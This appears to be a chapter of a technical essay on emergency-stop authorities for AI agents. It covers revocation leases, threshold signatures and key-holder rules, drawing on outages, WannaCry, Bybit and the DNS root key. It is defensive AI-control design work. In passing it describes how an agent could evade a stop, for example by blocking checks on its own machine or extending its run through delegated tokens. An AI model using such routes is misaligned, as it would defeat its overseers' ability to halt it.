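Browsers have faced this choice for years. A browser could use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask a certificate authority whether it had revoked a site's certificate. Google Chrome engineer Adam Langley explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why all browsers accepted the certificate if no answer came.

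Connections to the checking servers sometimes failed at random. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, so a browser that insisted on checking that page's certificate would lock the guest out. If browsers blocked every site whose certificate they couldn't check, an attacker could also make many websites unreachable by overloading one checking server. Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* also describes a fear that users would leave the first browser to block sites this way.

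Because they failed open, browsers that checked certificates could still open sites when the checking service was down, as happened with Google's own sites, according to the blog agwa.name. But failing open also made the check nearly useless against a serious attacker. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic, for example with a fake Wi-Fi network, and can then usually block the check too. *Handling OCSP check failures* (Tiemann, 2010) quotes a message making this point to Firefox's developers. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on the blog ImperialViolet, Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Successful checks were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second.

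Chrome stopped making most of these checks. Instead, Google compiles a list of the most important revocations and sends it to every copy of the browser. An attacker must block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check during an attack. But the list covers only a small share of revocations.

Langley thought failing open still made sense where the attacker could not easily block the check. For example, someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually has no control over the victim's internet connection. For AI agents, this depends on where the check runs. A supplier's server can check a purchasing agent's credential over its own connection, which the agent normally can't block. A check on the agent's own machine offers little protection if the agent can change that machine's network settings.

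### Apple's slow server

Macs check the developer's certificate with an Apple server almost every time a user opens a signed app. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, that server had problems. Apps took minutes to launch, even on Macs running older versions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Server Issues During Big Sur’s Launch Goobered Up Other MacOS Versions*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) says many users could not open their everyday apps for several hours.

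Apple had designed the security check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection opened apps unchecked. But during the outage, Macs could reach the server and got no response, and according to Daring Fireball (2020), the design apparently did not cover that case. The developer Jeff Johnson found that blocking the connection to the server fixed the problem (*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch*, 2020), though this also disabled the security check.

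A short time limit would have prevented most of the disruption. If the Mac had stopped waiting after two seconds, a slow server would have delayed each launch by two seconds.

A system that returns wrong answers is harder to handle than one that responds slowly. During the AWS outage of October 2025, customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. AWS had designed its support site to skip an account check if the check failed, but the system behind the check returned invalid answers instead of none, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

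Apple's online check could get a revocation to every Mac in minutes, while the older method, apparently a list of revoked certificates stored on each Mac, could take two weeks or more. Mistakes also spread faster online, as when an accidental revocation blocked some old HP printer software. Four days after the failure, Apple promised "strong protections against server failure" and a way for users to opt out of the checks.

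### How a lease limits both dangers

A lease is a compromise between failing open and failing closed. An agent that cannot reach the authority keeps running, but only until its current permission expires. The operating licences proposed for AI chips would be leases if they had to be renewed.

Suppose each lease lasts an hour and the agent's program renews it every 10 minutes. The authority stops the agent by refusing the next renewal. If an attacker blocks the authority's messages, the agent can keep using its last lease for at most an hour.

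If the authority goes down, every agent will have renewed within the past 10 minutes, so each will have between 50 and 60 minutes left. An outage shorter than 50 minutes stops no agents, and one longer than an hour stops them all. If renewals are evenly spread, a 57-minute outage stops 70% of the agents.

In general, for a lease of length L renewed every R:

- a blocked stop takes effect within L
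- an outage shorter than L − R stops nobody
- an outage longer than L stops everyone
- an outage of length d, between those two, stops a share (d − (L − R)) / R of the agents

These results assume that an agent's program retries every few seconds after a failed renewal. If it retried only every 10 minutes, its last attempt could come 10 minutes before the lease expired, and the longest safe outage would fall from 50 minutes to 40. The services the agent uses must also check the expiry time themselves, since a harmful agent may ignore it. A service whose clock runs two minutes slow will keep accepting the lease for two minutes after it expires.

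No other design can avoid this trade-off if silence is the only signal available to the gateway. Let G be the longest outage that agents must survive. An agent that keeps running through any silence of length G will also run for that long after a stop command is blocked, so no design can guarantee that it halts sooner. A lease guarantees that it halts within G + R, where R is the renewal interval. Renewing more often shortens R but adds traffic. A million agents send about 1,700 requests a second if they renew every 10 minutes, and about 17,000 if they renew every minute. A second channel, such as a separate network, can help because the attacker then has to block both.

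| Lease | Renewed every | A blocked stop takes effect within | Outages that stop nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Under 50 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 1 day | Under 23 hours |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | Under 80 hours |
| 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | Under 30 days |

A lease may need to last more than an hour to keep agents running through an outage like Amazon's. The service that issues temporary credentials had errors and delays for 88 minutes that night and again for 88 minutes the next morning. If no renewals had succeeded in those periods, one-hour leases would have stopped every agent twice. Two-hour leases renewed every 10 minutes would have stopped none, but would have let a harmful agent run for up to an hour longer.

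Leases also make it harder to halt every agent by attacking the authority. With one-hour leases, an attacker has to keep the authority offline for at least 50 minutes before any agent stops, which gives the authority's staff some time to respond.

### Let's Encrypt's shorter certificates

The last two rows of the table describe website certificates from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues them for free. It has moved away from online checks and towards certificates that expire sooner.

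On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service, which let browsers check whether a certificate had been revoked. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each check revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service also took a lot of resources to run. At its peak that year it handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Let's Encrypt now provides revocation information only by publishing lists of revoked certificates.

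It also dropped Must-Staple, an option that required a website to supply a recent signed statement that its certificate was still valid. Langley had suggested this as a way to get the effect of short-lived certificates, but very few subscribers used it, according to ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt.

In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is so unreliable that a thief with a website's key may keep using it until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The shorter certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* said in July that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, before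 an industry limit of 47 days starts in March 2029.

Let's Encrypt's *Integration Guide* recommends renewing a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life, which leaves 80 hours to deal with an outage. Its example schedule retries failed renewals after one minute, then 10 minutes, then 100 minutes, and then once a day, so the last attempt before expiry comes about 74 hours after the first failure. If an outage lasted 75 hours from the first attempt, the certificate would expire unless an administrator intervened, even though the authority would be back five hours before the expiry.

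An authority may also deliberately stop issuing certificates. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt temporarily halted issuance after finding that certificates linking its new roots to its old ones lacked a field that industry policy required. Revocation kept working and most subscribers were not affected, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). But if agents need leases to keep running, a long enough pause in issuance stops all of them, even if nothing has crashed.

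A contributor to the forum thread *Using shortlived in Prod* advises people with short-lived certificates to keep a second certificate authority ready. A second authority would also protect agents from outages, but both authorities would have to act to stop a harmful agent, as with two independent roots.

### The web address that held back WannaCry

In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Before encrypting anything, it tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. It encrypted the files only if the connection failed, and otherwise exited. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher at Kryptos Logic, stopped the outbreak by accident when he registered the address.

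In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins argued that the check was probably a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis rather than an intentional kill switch. Researchers often run malware in closed test environments, some of which answer every request, so an answer from a nonexistent address would suggest that somebody was studying the program.

This stop failed open, meaning that the malware ran unless it got an answer from the address. Hutchins had to keep the address online, or new infections would have started encrypting files again. By 19 May, it had received 416,989 connections from programs other than browsers, almost all from infections it had stopped, according to MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017).

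Attackers tried to take WannaCry's kill-switch domain offline almost as soon as news of it became public. They used Mirai botnets, networks of hijacked devices that flood a target with traffic. IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?* blamed the makers of WannaCry, but Marcus Hutchins, who had registered the domain, thought the attacks came from unrelated people using copies of Mirai, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, was also attacked after he registered the domain used by a second version of WannaCry.

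Well-meaning defenders could also disable the stop by blocking its address because it looked malicious. The SANS Internet Storm Center told organisations not to block the address and, if their computers could not reach it, to set up an internal website to answer in its place. One reader commented that his internet provider had cut him off just for opening a page that linked to the address.

Keeping an internal copy of the stop orders is also a good precaution for AI agents. If the authority signs its orders, any server can pass them on without being able to forge one, and an attacker has to block every server that holds a copy to keep an order from reaching the agents.

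### How one failure spreads

A working stop authority can still be unreachable if something it depends on fails. Amazon's 2025 outage began in the system that maintains the entries for its DynamoDB database in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. Three independent copies of a program update these entries. One copy checked that its set of addresses was newer than the set in use, but it ran so late that it overwrote an even newer set. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which removed every address, and other programs could no longer find the database.

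The outage also affected customers who had no obvious connection to the database. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, looked up some users' permissions in Virginia even when their data was elsewhere, so customers around the world could not run queries with those identities for about an hour and a half. Customers with local Redshift accounts were not affected. A company's agents on three continents could likewise all stop if they renewed their leases in one place and that place failed.

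The harm from the outage also depended on what happened when a lease expired. Amazon's leases on its physical servers lapsed, which prevented changes such as starting new virtual machines, but virtual machines already running carried on. When credentials expired on some Redshift machines, Redshift's software tried to replace the machines, but Amazon could not start new ones. The last affected Redshift customers got their service back more than 25 hours after the database recovered. An agent whose lease expires should therefore lose the ability to act but keep its memory and unfinished work, so that it needs only a new lease to resume.

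Facebook's outage of October 2021 started with a faulty command during network maintenance. Its name servers, which browsers use to find Facebook, were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the company's data centres. That is sensible when one server has a fault, because users go to another. But the command cut off all of them at once, so they all withdrew even though they still worked. ThousandEyes lists this link between the name servers and the data centres among four causes of the outage, which lasted several hours and also took down WhatsApp and Instagram. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from Facebook's data centres. Staff also lost their internal tools, according to an inside source quoted by CircleID (2021).

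Gateways for AI agents could avoid Facebook's mistake by comparing whether each can still reach the authority. If only one gateway loses contact, an attacker may be blocking it, and halting its agents does limited damage. If every gateway loses contact, an outage is more likely, and a longer lease is reasonable. An attacker could exploit this by taking the whole authority offline, so the extension needs a fixed limit.

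### Agents that run for days

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) discusses how a traveller could withdraw permission from agents booking a holiday. The traveller gives a coordinating agent a signed token, and the coordinator gives narrower tokens to agents that book flights and hotels. Revoking the coordinator's token works as an emergency stop, as long as the airline and the hotel check the whole chain of tokens before accepting a booking.

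If services can verify tokens entirely offline, revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible". Subramanian and Sengupta think an online check is usually worth the delay, but they also offer three designs meant to avoid depending on a central service:

- **Five-minute tokens.** Agents request a new token whenever the old one expires, and a revoked agent doesn't get one.
- **Checking each parent.** Every token names the one it came from, and the service follows the chain back to the traveller. Longer chains take longer to check.
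- **A cryptographic accumulator.** This is a published value that represents all valid tokens. Each agent carries a proof that its token is included, and the proof stops working after revocation.

Each design still has to handle an authority that does not respond. An agent that renews its five-minute tokens only when they expire has no margin for an outage, because the token lifetime (L) equals the renewal interval (R). Over a three-day run, it needs 864 tokens. If each request succeeds 99.9% of the time, the agent has only a 42% chance of finishing without an interruption. Renewing every minute would let it survive outages of up to four minutes, but an outage like Amazon's lasts far longer.

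Following the chain works only if the service can check every link. With an accumulator, a service that can't fetch the latest value must decide how old a value to accept, and that age limit works like the length of a lease. One advantage of the accumulator is that many servers can hold copies of the same value.

Delegation can also extend a lease past its apparent limit. Suppose the coordinator has a one-hour lease and, in its last minute, gives the hotel agent a token that lasts another hour. The hotel agent can then keep booking for almost two hours after the coordinator's last renewal. With k levels of agents, and leases and tokens that each last for time L, the delay can approach k × L. To prevent this, the system should make each token expire no later than the lease or token it came from.

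Even then, work that an agent has already started, such as the purchasing agent's queued order, may continue after the agent's token expires. A lease limits the harm from such work only if the service checks the lease again when the action becomes final, as it would with Zhu and Wang's fence.

It can be unclear who should issue the lease. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can set one lease for all its agents, and a group of organisations can agree on one. On the open internet, each service may have to decide for itself how long to trust an agent without fresh confirmation.

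The right lease length also depends on what the agent does. If a hijacked payment agent could send a thief $1,000 a minute and the stop command were blocked, the loss could reach $60,000 under a one-hour lease and $5,000 under a five-minute one. An agent that only summarises public reports could run on a one-day lease with little risk. An agent that does both could hold a separate lease for each task, so that a short outage would stop its payments but not its summaries.

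## Splitting the power to halt among several key holders

A stop authority signs its orders with a secret key. A thief who copies the key can halt every agent under that authority, and if the authority loses its only copy, nobody can sign a stop order. Keeping five copies in five safes protects against loss, but a thief then needs to break into only one of them. The authority can instead divide the power to sign among five holders, so that at least three must act together to sign an order. Engineers call this a 3-of-5 scheme, or t-of-n in general.

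### Sharing a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 scheme it uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each holder one point on the line

f(x) = 7 + 4x

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 11, holder 2 receives f(2) = 15 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 19. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can calculate f(0). Holders 1 and 2, for example, compute f(0) = 2 × 11 − 15 = 7.

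With ordinary numbers, one share reveals something about the secret. If holder 1 knows that the slope is a positive whole number, holder 1 can tell that the secret is less than 11. Real systems therefore keep only the remainder after dividing each share by a prime number. With 13 as the prime, the shares become 11, 2 and 6. Holders 1 and 2 compute 2 × 11 − 2 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing, because each of the 13 possible secrets fits a share of 11 with exactly one slope. Real systems can use primes with 76 digits or more.

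A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. Three points fix a parabola, and in general t points fix

f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x² + … + a<sub>t−1</sub>x<sup>t−1</sup>

where s is the secret and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random.

Secret sharing protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign a stop order, the holders must reassemble the key on some computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it.

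### Signing without reassembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this, because each holder computes part of the signature and the key never exists in one place. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such scheme, also known as RFC 9591. It produces Schnorr signatures, in which an ordinary signer with key s picks a random number r and publishes

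z = r + cs

together with a public commitment to r, a value that fixes r without revealing it. The challenge c is a number computed from the message, the public key and that commitment. The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so several people can each compute a part and add the results.

A coordinator, who needs no secrets, runs the two rounds:

1. **Commitment.** Each participating holder picks two random numbers, keeps them secret and sends the coordinator public commitments to them.
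2. **Signing.** The coordinator sends the holders the message and everyone's commitments. Each holder checks them, computes a share of the signature, sends it back and deletes the random numbers.

The coordinator then adds up the shares and checks the result against the group's public key.

To see why this works with the earlier numbers, suppose holder 1 picks the random number 3, holder 2 picks 5, and the challenge is 4. Holder 1 sends 3 + 4 × (2 × 11) = 91, which leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 13. Holder 2 sends 5 + 4 × (−2) = −3, which is equivalent to 10. The shares add up to 10. Someone with the whole key would have computed (3 + 5) + 4 × 7 = 36, which also leaves 10. Neither holder learns that the key is 7.

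FROST gives each holder a second random number and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments. This blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier schemes. Holders must never reuse a random number, since other participants could then work out the secret.

A gateway can check a FROST signature with the software it already uses for ordinary signatures. But the signature does not show which holders signed, so an authority that wants to hold signers responsible must keep a separate record.

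One bad holder can also spoil a signing attempt by refusing to answer or by sending a faulty share. The coordinator can identify a faulty share, exclude the holder who sent it and try again. In a 3-of-5 group, two bad holders can spoil at most two attempts. If the coordinator waits five minutes for each missing answer, those two attempts give the harmful agent ten more minutes. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, an add-on protocol that lets signing continue despite bad holders.

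It is safer for the holders to generate their key shares jointly, because a dealer who splits the key for them could secretly keep the original and sign alone. FROST would also not withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for an authority that expects to use the same key for many years.

### Choosing the threshold

If each holder is reachable with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least t of n can sign is

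Σ<sub>k=t…n</sub> C(n, k) q<sup>k</sup> (1 − q)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. The same formula gives the risk of misuse if q is instead the chance that an attacker controls a holder. Suppose each holder is reachable with probability 0.95 and compromised with probability 0.02.

| Signers required | A genuine order gets signed | An attacker can sign |
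|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | Almost 100% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.88% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | Almost 0% |

If any one of five key holders can order a halt, misuse is nearly five times as likely as with a single holder. If all five must sign, almost a quarter of genuine orders fail. A threshold in the middle makes both misuse and failed orders less likely than with a single holder.

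When any t of n holders can order a halt, an attacker must compromise t of them to forge an order and n − t + 1 to block one. If compromised holders also refuse to sign genuine orders, the 3-of-5 group's availability falls from 99.88% to 99.70%.

The 95% figure depends on the deadline. Someone who nearly always answers within a day may answer within five minutes only 60% of the time. If an emergency order had to be signed within five minutes, a 3-of-5 group of such people would manage it 68% of the time, and a 5-of-5 group 8% of the time.

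### Two-out-of-three voting in safety systems

Chemical plants face the same choice with sensors. If a plant relies on one pressure sensor, a fault in it can prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. Many plants install three and shut down when any two report danger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, this rule cuts both risks to about 0.03%. Two sensors, like the two certificate roots described earlier, can reduce one risk only by nearly doubling the other.

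Safety engineers allow for sensors failing together, because one technician may calibrate all three wrongly or the same dirt may block them. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of missing an emergency rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%, and shared causes account for roughly two-thirds of that 0.08%. The safety controllers that Triton attacked had this kind of weakness, because all their processors took their program from the same workstation.

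When one member of a 2-of-3 group goes on holiday, both of the others must answer, and the chance of getting a genuine order signed drops from 99.3% to about 90%, so the group needs deputies to cover absences.

### Bybit: genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. The money was in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction, and several people approved the one that moved it to the thieves.

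Bybit's signers used a web interface from another company, Safe. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the code the website delivered. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, so the attackers didn't need to steal or forge a key.

The binomial formula fails here because all the signers depended on one interface. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of controlling an interface that all five holders use. The risk of misuse then rises from 0.008% to about 0.11% for a 3-of-5 group, and from almost nothing to 0.1% for a 5-of-5 group. Adding more holders who use the same interface can't lower the risk below 0.1%.

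Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, so they don't approve arbitrary messages. This is easier with a stop order than with a blockchain transaction, which may appear on a signing device as a long string of code. A stop order can be one readable line with the agent's name, the number of agents affected and the time the order expires. Each holder could read it on a separate device running software from a different supplier.

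Key holders also need a way to check the reason for a stop. Five honest holders who read the same false incident report may all approve a wrongful stop, so at least one of them needs another source of evidence, such as a call to the company that runs the agent.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of divided control is the root key of DNS, the internet's directory. Computers that look up an address can check a chain of signatures that leads to this key. IANA manages it for ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

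IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part in activating the hardware that contains the signing key. The officers come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that operates the next key down the chain. Each officer keeps the key to a deposit box in a secure facility, where the smartcards stay. The policy publishes the PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every card that needs one, so the security comes from the boxes, the guarded rooms and the witnesses.

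The hardware holds the whole key, so this is not a threshold signature. IANA uses secret sharing for the backups, splitting their encryption key among a separate group of seven holders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. If three shares were lost, the other four would be useless. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, holders must therefore prove every year that they still have the cards storing their shares, and travel to a facility every five years to test or update them.

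IANA expects an emergency ceremony to take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. That would be far too slow to stop an agent, but it suits the root key because each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures in advance, each valid for no more than 21 days.

A faulty safe tested these arrangements in February 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that staff had found a fault in the safe's lock mechanism the day before a ceremony. Four days later, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported that a team had opened the safe. More officers in the room would not have helped, since they all depended on the same safe.

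Then the pandemic kept the key holders from travelling. IANA considered having them hand over their keys or drilling their boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. Four holders eventually passed their credentials to IANA staff, according to RIPE Labs (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) says that different employees kept the credentials, that only seven people would attend the ceremony and that the holders would follow by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, to postpone the next one.

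This kept the internet's directory working, but for a time one organisation's staff held more than the three credentials needed to activate the key. The outside holders could still watch, but they could no longer block a signature by staying away. An authority for AI agents should decide in advance who may stand in for an absent holder, and choose the substitutes from outside its own staff.

On 11 October 2026 IANA switched to a new DNS root key, only the second such change since signing began in 2010. IANA had generated the key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before using it, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Before the switch, ICANN said that more than 95% of the lookup servers reporting their status had adopted the new key, and warned that any server without it would cut off its users. JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*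 (2026) that ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October and was looking into reports of affected systems. The old key remains trusted until its planned revocation on 11 January 2027.

A stop authority that changes its key has the same problem, because a gateway without the new public key will reject genuine stop orders. The authority could distribute a standby key well in advance, as IANA does, which would also let it switch sooner if somebody stole the current key.

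### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the people who invent these schemes, could not decrypt the result of its own election because a trustee had permanently lost his key. The month-long online vote was meant to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reposted the association's explanation that this prevented any two trustees from working together to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

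The association decided to hold the election again, with a new vote that would need only two of three trustees (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The trustee who lost the key resigned, and the association promised clearer written procedures, according to Turner on the news site Digit.

The new rule fixes the lost-key problem but gives up the original protection, since two trustees can now collude. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. That would survive the loss of two keys and still require three people to collude, but it would mean finding two more trustees.

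The IACR could repeat its vote after discovering the lost key, but an authority that first learns of a missing key during an attack will fail to stop the agents. The regular drills with harmless test agents, described earlier, would also check the holders' keys if every holder took a turn at signing.

### Emergency councils on blockchains

Blockchain projects have used divided emergency powers more often. Programs on a blockchain can control large sums, and nobody may be able to halt or correct them unless the designers provided a way. Many projects therefore let a council act in an emergency if enough members sign.

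Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has a Security Council of twelve elected members, nine of whom must approve an emergency action. In April 2026 the council froze roughly $70 million in ether linked to a theft from another project, KelpDAO. It moved the ether to an address where it would stay until Arbitrum's governance decided to release it.

The freeze kept the money from the thief, but it also showed that nine people can take control of funds without the account owner's key. A court or government that wants someone's money frozen now knows it can ask these members. Requiring nine of the twelve to agree protects against a few corrupt members but would be slow in a sudden emergency. If each member independently had a 60% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance of at least nine answering in that time would be only 23%.

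On 1 April 2026, attackers took over the powers of the Security Council at Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, and stole roughly $280 million. The council's orders needed only two of five signatures and took effect without a delay. The attackers had obtained the signatures earlier, and Drift thought they had probably deceived the signers about what they were approving. An ordinary Solana transaction expires within a couple of minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce kept these approvals usable until the attackers were ready.

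With the figures used above, an attacker is about 50 times as likely to gain control of a 2-of-5 group as of a 3-of-5 group. That ratio overstates how much a third signature would have protected Drift, since someone who can deceive two members may well deceive another. A delay would have given the other members time to notice and cancel the takeover. An expiry time on each signature would have forced the attackers to deceive both signers shortly before the theft. IANA also signs in advance, but each root signature covers one fixed period and can't authorise anything else.

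At the lending service Compound, an emergency group called the "pause guardian" can suspend new loans, but only the full governance process can resume them. The group can't block withdrawals, so a wrongful pause does not trap customers' money.

### Rules for halting AI agents

Compound's rule would also suit AI agents, since a mistaken restart can release a harmful one. The table shows one possible set of rules for five holders, assuming each holder answers within five minutes 60% of the time and has a 2% chance of being compromised.

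| Order | Signers | Signed within five minutes | An attacker can sign | Limit on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | 1 of 5 | 99% | 9.6% | Lapses after an hour unless a second holder confirms it |
| Pause every agent on a service | 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.38% | Lapses after four hours unless a third holder confirms it |
| Restart early | 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.008% | Restarts a small group first |
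| Delete agents | 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.00008% | Takes effect after a day |

The 9.6% risk is acceptable only because the pause is narrow and short. But a compromised holder could renew it every hour, so a holder whose pause expires without confirmation should need a second signature to pause that agent again.

Automatic expiry can also release a harmful agent. An attacker who can't get three signatures for a restart could instead keep the holders from confirming the pause, for instance by flooding their phones with calls. For agents that could do serious harm, the pause should last long enough for the holders to meet in person. Alternatively, the agent could resume with fewer permissions when the pause expires.

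*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for restarts. Software halts an agent automatically when its behaviour drifts too far from an approved baseline. If the drift soon passes, the software can resume the agent by itself. If the drift persists, the agent stays halted until a registered person signs a decision to allow the restart, refuse it, or change the baseline.

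The signed record has two parts. The system supplies the evidence, including the time, the cause of the halt and a fingerprint of the agent's recent activity. The person supplies the decision, the reason for it and its scope. One signature covers both parts, so nobody can later attach the decision to different evidence. The system can't forge an approval because it doesn't have the person's key.

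Fernandez also describes a version that needs signatures from several people. Each person signs the same record separately, so the record shows who approved the restart, which a FROST signature does not. The software rejected all 2,000 simulated attempts to get past a two-person rule with one stolen key. This confirms that the program counts signatures correctly, but could not show whether two real people would resist the kind of deception that worked at Bybit.

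Under this proposal, a halted agent stays halted if the registered people are unreachable. That is sensible for an agent that moves money, but a hospital might need its agent back before anyone answers. The single-signer version also doesn't protect against a stolen key, and a registered person can still approve a harmful restart. The record only makes that person answerable afterwards.

Key holders can be held answerable only if their names are known. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the root key's past and present holders, with their countries and terms. Publishing names lets outsiders check that the holders are independent, but it also lets attackers know whom to phone, as the Twitter hackers phoned employees. An authority that publishes its holders' names should never accept a signature on the basis of a phone call, and should give holders a safe way to report being approached.

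For AI agents, the five holders might work for the model's host, a cloud company, a group of customers, a regulator and an independent testing organisation. One manager could pressure all of them if they worked for the host, and a government could order enough of them to sign if they all lived in its country. But a holder from a competing company might gain from a wrongful stop, and holders in distant time zones may be asleep when a stop order is urgent.

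None of these rules binds someone who can stop the agent without a signed order. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent whose identity a public blockchain checks at every step. The agent's key sits on one computer, so whoever runs that computer can still halt or seize the agent. The company that hosts a model can also refuse an agent's requests whether or not three of five holders agree, and a government can order the company to refuse them. The company could require the holders' signatures before its own staff use the hosting controls, but it would also need to keep a log that outsiders can inspect for stops that nobody signed.
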